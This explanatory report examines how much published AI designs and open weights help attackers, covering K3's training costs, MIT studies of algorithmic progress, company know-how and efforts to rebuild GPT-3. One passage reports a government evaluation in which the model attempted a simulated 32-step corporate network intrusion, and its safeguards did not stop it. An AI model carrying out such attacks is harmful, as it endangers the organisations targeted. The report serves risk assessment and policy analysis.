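Someone who only wants to use K3 doesn't need to understand its design, because the software that runs the weights already implements it. Chen and colleagues report that the model fits on a single server with Nvidia's B300 chips, and that in late July hosting companies charged at least $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100,000, which would pay for 1/260 of the training run, buys more than six billion output tokens.

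Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly measured what an attacker could do with Kimi K3. Their evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), appeared on 23 July, four days before the model's weights. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models |
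|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Browser-engine flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. K3 did much worse than the best closed models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards switched off, but better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks.

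That difference between K3 and GLM-5.2 is uplift as defined earlier, and it came from the weights. An attacker with only the technical report would have had Rots's 19.8-million-parameter model or whatever open-weight model was already available.

The weights also spare an attacker most of the cost of changing the model. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, rebuilt parts of its software to fine-tune all of K3's weights and used it to train a coding agent. The company sells this as a service, so its customers can adapt K3 without owning a cluster or repeating the main training run. The model's size made the work demanding, and the engineers had to know the architecture, but they could have learned it from the weights and the code that runs them. Moonshot reworked the design for K3.1 Pro and released that model's weights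 in November, so anyone who had downloaded K3 could move to a newer model without training anything.

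## The MIT experiments on how much compute a better design saves

Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain for K3 comes from comparing two models from one company, and it includes the effects of the data and training recipe as well as the design. Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group MIT FutureTech, studied the whole field. In a paper from November 2025, which they have since revised, they tried to work out which changes reduced the compute needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. They also checked whether a better design saves as much in a small training run as in a large one, which matters because most attackers have far less compute than the developers who publish.

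### The 22,000-fold estimate

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier result. For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered test results for 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens, and they let both count for more with every passing year:

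effective parameters = parameters × *e*^(*a* × years)

effective tokens = tokens × *e*^(*b* × years)

The values of *a* and *b* that best fit the test results give the speed of progress. By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that makes a 22,000-fold gain. (Gundlach and colleagues date the same figure from 2012.)

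Ho and colleagues warned against taking the number too literally. They saw no gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data, and they suspected that some recent methods help small models little or not at all. They also tried versions of the formula in which better methods change how steeply error falls with size. Those versions fitted about as well, so they could not tell from the data whether progress had helped runs of all sizes equally or mainly the largest ones.

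Whitfill (2025) raised another problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Some developers have better methods than others at any given time, and a developer may decide how much compute to use partly based on how good its methods are. A formula that accounts for methods only by date will then confuse the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

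### What the small improvements add up to

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they changed one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same validation loss.

| Change | Part of | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it | Architecture | 1.87 |
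| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the rule for adjusting weights | Training recipe | 1.67 |
| "Rotary" instead of "sinusoidal" encoding of word order | Architecture | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each layer | Architecture | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Training recipe | Under 1.05 |

When combined, even these modest gains amount to less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built an old-style transformer by reversing four changes at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The separate gains in that comparison multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain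 was 7.9.

They attribute this to components being suited to one another. A Model T engine might do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would overstate how much engines mattered. Adding up the gains that developers report for each component of a new design will therefore probably overstate the benefit of copying it. The division of K3's gain into parts has the same weakness.

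### A gain that grows with compute

Together, all the measured changes, including the move from LSTMs, cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. To look for the rest of the savings, Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain *f(C)* changes with compute *C*. An experiment at one size gives only one point on that curve.

They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same kind of web text. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The best results at each level of compute closely followed two curves:

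transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The two curves also give the gain for someone who spends a budget *B* on a transformer. Setting the losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

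gain ∝ *B*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *B*^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the budget multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. But the modern and old-style transformers have almost the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), and so do transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. Modernizing the transformer and switching to AdamW therefore help by about the same factor at every size tested.

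The paper's other scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Under the Kaplan scaling rule from 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but diverge in large ones. The Chinchilla rule is part of the training recipe, takes one sentence to explain and has been public for four years.

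### Rebuilding the decade

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, and combined the gains:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The last factor includes an estimate of 2 for mixture of experts, taken from other studies. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many minor improvements could explain the gap, as could an error in the exponents.

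Such an error would greatly change the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't fix the curves at that point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the progress in every variant, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

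Ho, whose own estimate was at stake, finds the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive but says the extrapolation "heroically" covers five orders of magnitude. The effect of scale might change over that range. The MIT researchers also concede that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, and better settings could narrow the gap.

### Who gains from a published design

If a design's advantage grows with compute, a small group gains less from it than a large laboratory, even in proportion to its budget, as Gundlach and colleagues also conclude. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware. They also write that developers at the frontier saw gains "in the tens of thousands", which does not fit their revised total of 3,360.

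*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to its limit in a simple model, where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Once *A* exceeds a group's *T*, better methods don't help that group until it gets more compute. The paper uses this as an extreme case. It also says that Gundlach and colleagues proved the bias towards large scales "conclusively", but that is too strong a claim for an extrapolation from runs this small.

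The conclusion does not cover every design. The transformer components in the ablations give a small attacker about the same gain as a large laboratory, but the gain is small for both. Only an unusual design such as the transformer favours the large developer, and attackers have had the transformer since 2017, so its 352-fold gain was available to them without any new publication. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that measured progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because in their calculation the method gives a constant factor of 2.

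The low gains in the MIT experiments were measured at a budget that almost any attacker could exceed. The MIT runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the chip speed used to estimate K3's training cost, Karpathy's $73 run took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and $100,000 would buy about 7 × 10²². Grok 4's training run was still about 7,000 times larger than the $100,000 one. If someone published a design whose advantage over today's transformers grew with compute as steeply as the transformer's advantage over LSTMs did, the curves imply that xAI would gain about 30 times as much as the group with $100,000.

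Comparing each actor with its own budget can still mislead, because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. Suppose such a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train with current methods, or about $14 million at the prices used for K3. A design with a gain of 1.33 would lower the cost to about $10 million. A scale-dependent design with a gain of 100 at that size would lower it to $140,000, even if the same design did nothing for a model trained on a laptop. The relevant gain is the one at the size of the dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that falling compute needs could eventually bring catastrophically dangerous models within reach of small clusters that nobody monitors. The MIT results don't rule that out, but they suggest that it would take a rare kind of discovery, or many ordinary ones.

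Scale dependence also makes it more valuable for a follower to know that a design works at frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unremarkable or even harmful in small tests, so a company has to spend heavily to find out that it works. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher, on the opposite problem, that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". On the other hand, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to find as compute grows, because their advantage becomes too large to miss. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. A follower with enough chips might therefore soon find the design on its own.

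### Designs the experiments did not cover

The study only goes up to 2023, and later work suggests that, in at least one case, it understates how much the gain from a better design depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every size. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that its advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute, and predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. Forethought cites another study that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute, which would make a modern mixture-of-experts design more valuable to a large developer than the MIT figures imply.

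*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by a group at the University of Chicago, supports the same conclusion. The group trained small models at two sizes. Methods expected to help at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Methods expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and only caught up with the baseline as the models grew. A small group that copied a frontier design piece by piece could therefore end up with a worse model than if it had used a simple design.

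Results for optimisers, the rules that turn errors into changes in the weights, are more mixed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares newer optimisers with AdamW. The advantage of Muon, a popular recent optimiser and part of Kimi K2's training recipe, shrank in larger runs. With the right settings, the advantage of the paper's own method, ADANA, grew instead and reached about 1.4. Some recent improvements may therefore be worth more to a small developer than to a large one.

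K3's attention design exists largely to make inputs of a million tokens practical. The MIT models read only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments could not measure that benefit. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations also misses other kinds of progress. Some changes barely reduce FLOP but stop large runs from failing, and FlashAttention computes attention faster without changing the number of operations.

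A critic complained online that the paper tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and listed over a dozen from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's recent models. One author replied that newer forms of attention, Muon, long-context methods and reinforcement learning were important but outside the paper's scope, since its purpose was to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues over the same years. That defence is fair, but it also means that the paper's figures don't measure what a design from 2026 would add.

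### What people count as algorithmic progress

The exchange took place under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes (2026). Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, thinks the term covers five different things:

- changes to the core learning method, such as architecture and optimisers
- methods that make long inputs practical
- tuning for particular chips and training setups
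- better data, including data from stronger models
- changes that add abilities, such as reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools

He estimates that, excluding the transformer itself, the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Tuning for particular hardware can bring large savings, but they are limited because no chip can use more than its full capacity. A published architecture includes part of the first category, much of the second, and little of the other three.

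Byrnes applied the list to Karpathy's cheap copy of GPT-2. He suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost could plausibly be split into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning method, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but a later experiment also found that data mattered more than design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one public training corpus and one open model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, and six years of better architecture and training methods gave 3.7.

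Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, whereas Patel and Han measured scores on ten fairly easy tests and suspect that careful filtering helps large models less. The corpora they used are also free to download, so a small group can already get that 12-fold gain whether or not anyone publishes another architecture. Patel and Han think the main value of the design changes was to make very large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down as models and clusters grew. That benefit goes almost entirely to developers who can afford such runs.

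Estimates of the yearly rate vary so much partly because they count different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its estimate on benchmark scores, which reflect better data and some post-training as well as better design. The paper notes that there was too little data to test for scale dependence.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning method since 2018, without the transformer | About 1.3-fold |
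| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes, 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods they could account for, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Main training run, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Range from a 2024 study | 2- to 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of benchmark scores | Median about 10-fold, range 2 to 400 |
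| Epoch AI (Ho's own guess) | All training, including post-training | About 10-fold, probably 2 to 50 |

The higher figures are hard to explain by architecture. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not that different. He attributes most of the gain to better data and part of it to scale dependence. Using figures from the first version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, but only a 155-fold gain if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

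Post-training is the largest gap in this evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the compute in the main training run, though with much more computation per answer. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it, but knows of no study that measures the gain at different sizes. An attacker could get around that limit by applying reinforcement learning to a large open-weight model.

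Amodei has guessed that better methods now cut the compute needed about fourfold a year, counting improvements in architecture and in how efficiently models run on hardware. Byrnes objects that this rate would mean a 16,000-fold reduction over seven years, and suspects that Amodei counts some hardware improvements twice. Some readers replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Amodei can also see methods that Anthropic has never published, which experiments on public designs could not include.

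## The MIT study of 809 models: what companies know beyond the published design

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for indirect evidence of companies' unpublished knowledge. They collected test scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then measured how much better some companies' models did than their compute would predict. Compute explains most of the best models' lead. But companies differ greatly in how much compute they need to reach a modest score, and this difference matters more for an attacker.

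### How the study separates compute from know-how

Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The main test is MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and physics. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

A score cannot exceed 100%, so each further point gets harder to win near the top. The study therefore converts scores, corrected for guessing, into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 2.2. It then fits this formula:

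ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

The period effect is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it reflects progress that the whole field shares. The company effect is the same for all of one developer's models and is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The model effect is whatever remains.

Since tenfold more compute adds 0.79, any other effect has an equivalent in compute:

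gain = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

The period effect for the last part of the sample is 0.69, which gives a gain of about 7.5-fold, or an average of about threefold a year over the roughly 21 months between early 2023 and late 2024. But the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, so the formula shows no further shared progress after that.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, company effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models and includes the effects of fine-tuning, specialisation, luck and errors in the data. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45%.

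The sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. On the leaderboard, 770 of the models derive from only 211 base models, and the study assigns each modified version the training compute of the model it came from.

### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues use the formula to explain why the best score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also use it to explain why major developers later needed less compute to score at least 15%. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about a fiftieth of the compute.

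| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. By the study's calculation, compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, summarised in the abstract as 80–90% at the frontier. This is good evidence that a rival with the leaders' methods but without their chips would stay far behind.

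The exact percentage is much less certain than the importance of compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so the study uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would contribute +2.2 instead of +2.9.

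The formula may also overstate the effect of compute in large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted it to only the larger models from major developers, tenfold more compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, compute would contribute about 1.7 of the rise to GPT-4.5. It would still be the largest factor but no longer account for the whole rise.

To check their result, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best model at the end of the period was then DeepSeek-V3, for which they give a training compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. That matches six operations for each of the model's 671 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so its training took about one-eighteenth of that compute. The score rose by 1.8 in log-odds. If we correct only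 the DeepSeek-V3 figure and keep the same formula, compute's contribution to that rise falls from +1.5 to about +0.5.

This error is important in a study of know-how because a mixture of experts is an architectural choice. The analysis counts operations that the design avoided as if DeepSeek had performed them. The error probably also explains part of DeepSeek's low company effect. Most of the 809 models are not mixtures of experts, so it might not change the overall fit much, but the check does little to confirm the 80–90% figure.

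### Companies that need less compute

Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest company effects. Their models were about 61 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, the study's baseline. Meta's were about five times as efficient as the baseline, and Microsoft's were about 13 times as efficient as Meta's.

A secret architecture cannot explain that difference. Microsoft and Meta released the weights of most of these models, so anyone could inspect the designs. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has much the same layer structure as Meta's Llama 2. Epoch AI cites the Phi models as an example of how synthetic data can improve efficiency. Mertens and colleagues include datasets, fine-tuning strategies, teacher models and engineering skill in the company effect.

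Minitron 4B is an example of how much a larger "teacher" model can reduce the compute needed to train a small one. Nvidia made it by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left on the original model's outputs. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP is far too low to include the training of that original model. Part of the 50-fold reduction since Flan UL2 is therefore due to compute that Nvidia had already used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives an older example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

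An attacker can use the same shortcut by distilling an open-weight model, which requires no new information about architecture. Mertens and colleagues warn that efficient small models lower the cost of misuse, though not necessarily the cost of access to the most advanced technology.

The study provides much less evidence about the companies that keep their architectures secret. The estimated effects for OpenAI and Anthropic are gains of about 10 and 9, but the sample contains few of their models, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. Both companies may have valuable secrets that this method cannot detect.

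Even within one company, efficiency varies widely. After allowing for compute, release date and company, the model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, the difference is 186-fold. Each model's developers could use everything their company knew, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. Some companies may have trained certain models for mathematics or code and others for general questions. The 41-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much an outsider would gain from a company's best methods.

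The 50-fold fall in compute also applies to only one fairly easy target, a score of 15%. Llama 2 70B scored twice that, and nobody considers a model at that level dangerous. Including small developers makes the fall close to 8,000-fold, but that figure depends on the smallest model to reach 15%, which may have done so only because of a lucky score or an error in the data. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and its data end in March 2025. Reasoning is now standard in frontier models, and it may have changed how much know-how matters relative to compute.

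### A model that is dangerous enough

An attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack, so the面important factor is how fast the cost of training one falls. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread as costs fall, from the largest developers to companies with moderate budgets and eventually to individuals.

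Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when a small developer catches up in this sense. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so the small developer's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the frontier developer's by a larger factor *b*. If both start from *C*₀, the difference in performance after *t* years is

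gap = *P*(*b*ᵗ · *C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ · *C*₀)

where *P* turns effective compute into performance. If performance has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap shrinks to zero. Chess against humans is an example: a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program wins hardly any more games against people. Without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of the tasks that a model can complete appears to grow much faster than that, so frontier developers could stay ahead on this measure indefinitely.

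Some dangerous capabilities resemble chess against humans, where a program that already wins reliably gains little by improving. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvements may add little to the harm. But an attacker also cares about how many targets a model can attack, how fast it works and whether it can adapt to active defenders. A fixed threshold describes these poorly, because a defender with a better model can raise the level an attacker has to reach.

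Where a fixed threshold does apply, secrecy mainly delays attackers, and a published design helps them by saving that time. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secret methods could slow the small developer considerably, but in their model the developer still catches up as long as some progress reaches everyone.

Suppose that training a dangerous enough model costs 100 times an attacker's budget. A design with a gain of 2.5, Moonshot's figure for K3, lowers that to 40 times. Gains multiply, so a logarithmic scale shows how much of the distance the attacker has covered:

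share of the gap closed = log 2.5 ÷ log 100 ≈ 0.20

If the compute needed falls threefold a year anyway, the time saved is

log 2.5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.83 years, or about ten months

The attacker reaches the threshold after about 40 months instead of 50. On the day of publication, the design lets someone cross the threshold only if they have between 40% and 100% of the compute that older methods required. A follower developer is much more likely than a criminal group to have that much.

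The time saved depends heavily on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year from its statistical model, with a range from no progress to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, looks at models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach a given score. Its median rate is 16-fold a year and its weighted average is 60-fold, both including post-training.

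| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to close a 100-fold gap | Months with a 2.5-fold gain | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 6-fold | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| 16-fold | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 60-fold | 13 | 11 | 3 |

If the faster estimates are right, a single design matters less, but attackers will reach the threshold much sooner with or without it. Cheaper chips have a similar effect. The table also assumes that the attacker gets all of K3's gain, which includes improvements in data and training. Someone who could copy only Attention Residuals, with a gain of 1.25, would save between two and three months at the threefold rate.

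However, the yearly rate is partly a result of publication. An attacker benefits from general progress only when developers publish their methods or others rediscover them. If many developers stopped publishing and the rate available to outsiders fell from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, the same 2.5-fold design would save an attacker about 20 months. Any single publication can look harmless because so many others will follow it.

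### What a follower still has to pay for

The worked example also assumes that the attacker can spend the whole budget on one successful training run. Even experienced developers use most of their compute for other work. For example, MIT CSAIL Alliances points out in its notes on a workshop that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers a single run and none of the experiments that led to the recipe.

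MiniMax and Z.ai had access to years of published designs, but Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs still took less than a quarter of the companies' spending on research and development compute. They compared the companies' reported spending with the probable cost of training the models the companies released.

If copying from the leaders saved most of the experimentation, followers should spend a much larger share on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's estimated share of 22.6% seems to fit this prediction, but about 40% of its spending on final runs went on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%, similar to Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu could not also subtract the experiments behind the video models. They consider the evidence on catching up inconclusive.

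Some of these experiments help a company adapt a published design to its own models, as Z.ai's later work on attention shows. When Z.ai tried DeepSeek's compressed form of attention with the Muon optimiser, the models did worse than with an older, simpler method. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai fixed this by letting the weights of different attention heads (parts of a layer that work in parallel) change at different scales. Z.ai also cut the number of heads by a third and enlarged each one, because DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit Nvidia's H800 chip.

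MiniMax had trouble even with a design of its own. Its earlier Text-01 model mixed full attention with a more efficient linear form, but its M2 model went back to full attention throughout. MiniMax (2025) explains in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the efficient methods could not yet reliably beat full attention in a production system. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that these methods had weakened the model's ability to connect several scattered clues. The standard tests at the time MiniMax built Text-01 did not reliably detect such losses.

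MiniMax's engineers tried many variants before giving up, including different ways of encoding word order and of mixing the two kinds of attention. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running language models, concludes from this that efficient attention also needs mature evaluation, data and infrastructure. Nine months after M2, Moonshot released K3 with linear attention in most of its layers, and by then MiniMax was planning to use sparse attention in M3. Two capable companies had spent heavily on similar published ideas and, for a time, reached opposite conclusions.

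These cases suggest that integration knowledge is scarce and that a description of a model's layers provides little of it. The spending figures alone are not enough to prove this, because they also cover synthetic data, unreleased models and research on new ideas. A company competing with the next frontier model has to explore more than an attacker who only wants a copy of the last one.

If an attacker had to divide a budget as Z.ai does, only about an eighth of it would be left for the final run. The gap in the worked example would then be about 800-fold instead of 100-fold. Closing the extra eightfold gap would take another 23 months at the threefold rate, more than twice the time that the published design saves. Publishing fixes and working code could shorten this delay considerably. For example, Z.ai's solution for attention is now public, so the next developer to combine DeepSeek's design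 with Muon can skip those experiments.

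## GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1: how outsiders rebuilt systems they could not download

Z.ai could read DeepSeek's papers and download its weights. Other teams have tried to match systems with much less information and no access to the weights. OpenAI published the design of its language model GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the weights. Later that year DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, outlined the ideas behind its protein model AlphaFold 2 but left out nearly all the details. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but kept the method behind it secret. Outsiders came close to matching all three systems, and the time they took gives a rough idea of how much the missing information would have helped.

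### GPT-3: a published design without the weights

OpenAI's May 2020 paper gave the number and width of GPT-3's layers and most of its training settings. The model had 175 billion parameters and nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, which was already public. OpenAI withheld the weights and training code, and offered access through an online service.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarises case studies by the researcher Ben Cottier, dates the first model better than GPT-3 to December 2020, seven months later. This was Gopher, which DeepMind did not announce for another year. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. It was the same size as GPT-3, and Meta released it to selected researchers in May 2022.

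Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that they largely followed GPT-3's published settings, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. Without worked examples in the prompt, their model, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks and did worse on a few others. With examples, it fell somewhat further behind on average.

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI, and that compute for the whole project cost $6 million, compared with $49 million. Most of the saving on the final run came from newer chips, so it is weak evidence of how much the paper helped. He separately estimates that knowing all the settings of a model like GPT-3 saves about 8% (range 1% to 20%) of the compute cost of copying it, or $440,000.

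Meta's engineers had to learn the rest by running into problems, which they recorded in a 114-page logbook that Meta released with the model. Training used 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips and ran from early November 2021 to early January 2022. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times.

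The training was also unstable, and nobody could have worked out the fixes from a diagram of the layers. Several times the loss shot up instead of falling, and the engineers went back to a saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and continued. They had to choose a copy in which the numbers in the final layer were not already growing out of control. They also tightened the limit on how much one batch of text could change the weights. At one point they replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain gradient descent, but progress stalled and they switched back.

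*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes based on the logbook, adds that a bug in the code for splitting the model across chips ruined some early test runs. It also quotes the team's warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the run, the chips made useful progress only 52% to 59% of the time. If the $2,500 covers the whole cluster, the lost three to four weeks cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million, three or four times what Cottier thinks the published settings saved.

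Other teams had an easier time. *BLOOM* (2022) describes training a 176-billion-parameter model a few months later, with one or two chip failures a week and a single jump in the loss, from which the model quickly recovered. Meta's difficulties were therefore not inevitable, but a team with only the architecture can't know in advance whether it will face them.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to copy GPT-3 from the published paper. It used GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, let it use its chips for free. After more than a year, EleutherAI had a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. It knew as much about the design as Meta did but had far less compute and mostly part-time contributors.

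OpenAI also withheld the software that spread GPT-3's training across many chips. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a free program for training large models, replaced much of it, and Meta, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all used it. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier calls this kind of process a "diffusion cascade", in which other developers gradually publish what the first one withheld. A graduate student who had copied GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that with Megatron and enough money, even a high school student could do it. Money is still the difficulty for attackers. Cottier concludes that compute was the largest obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by the expertise to train them.

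### AlphaFold 2: five ideas and few details

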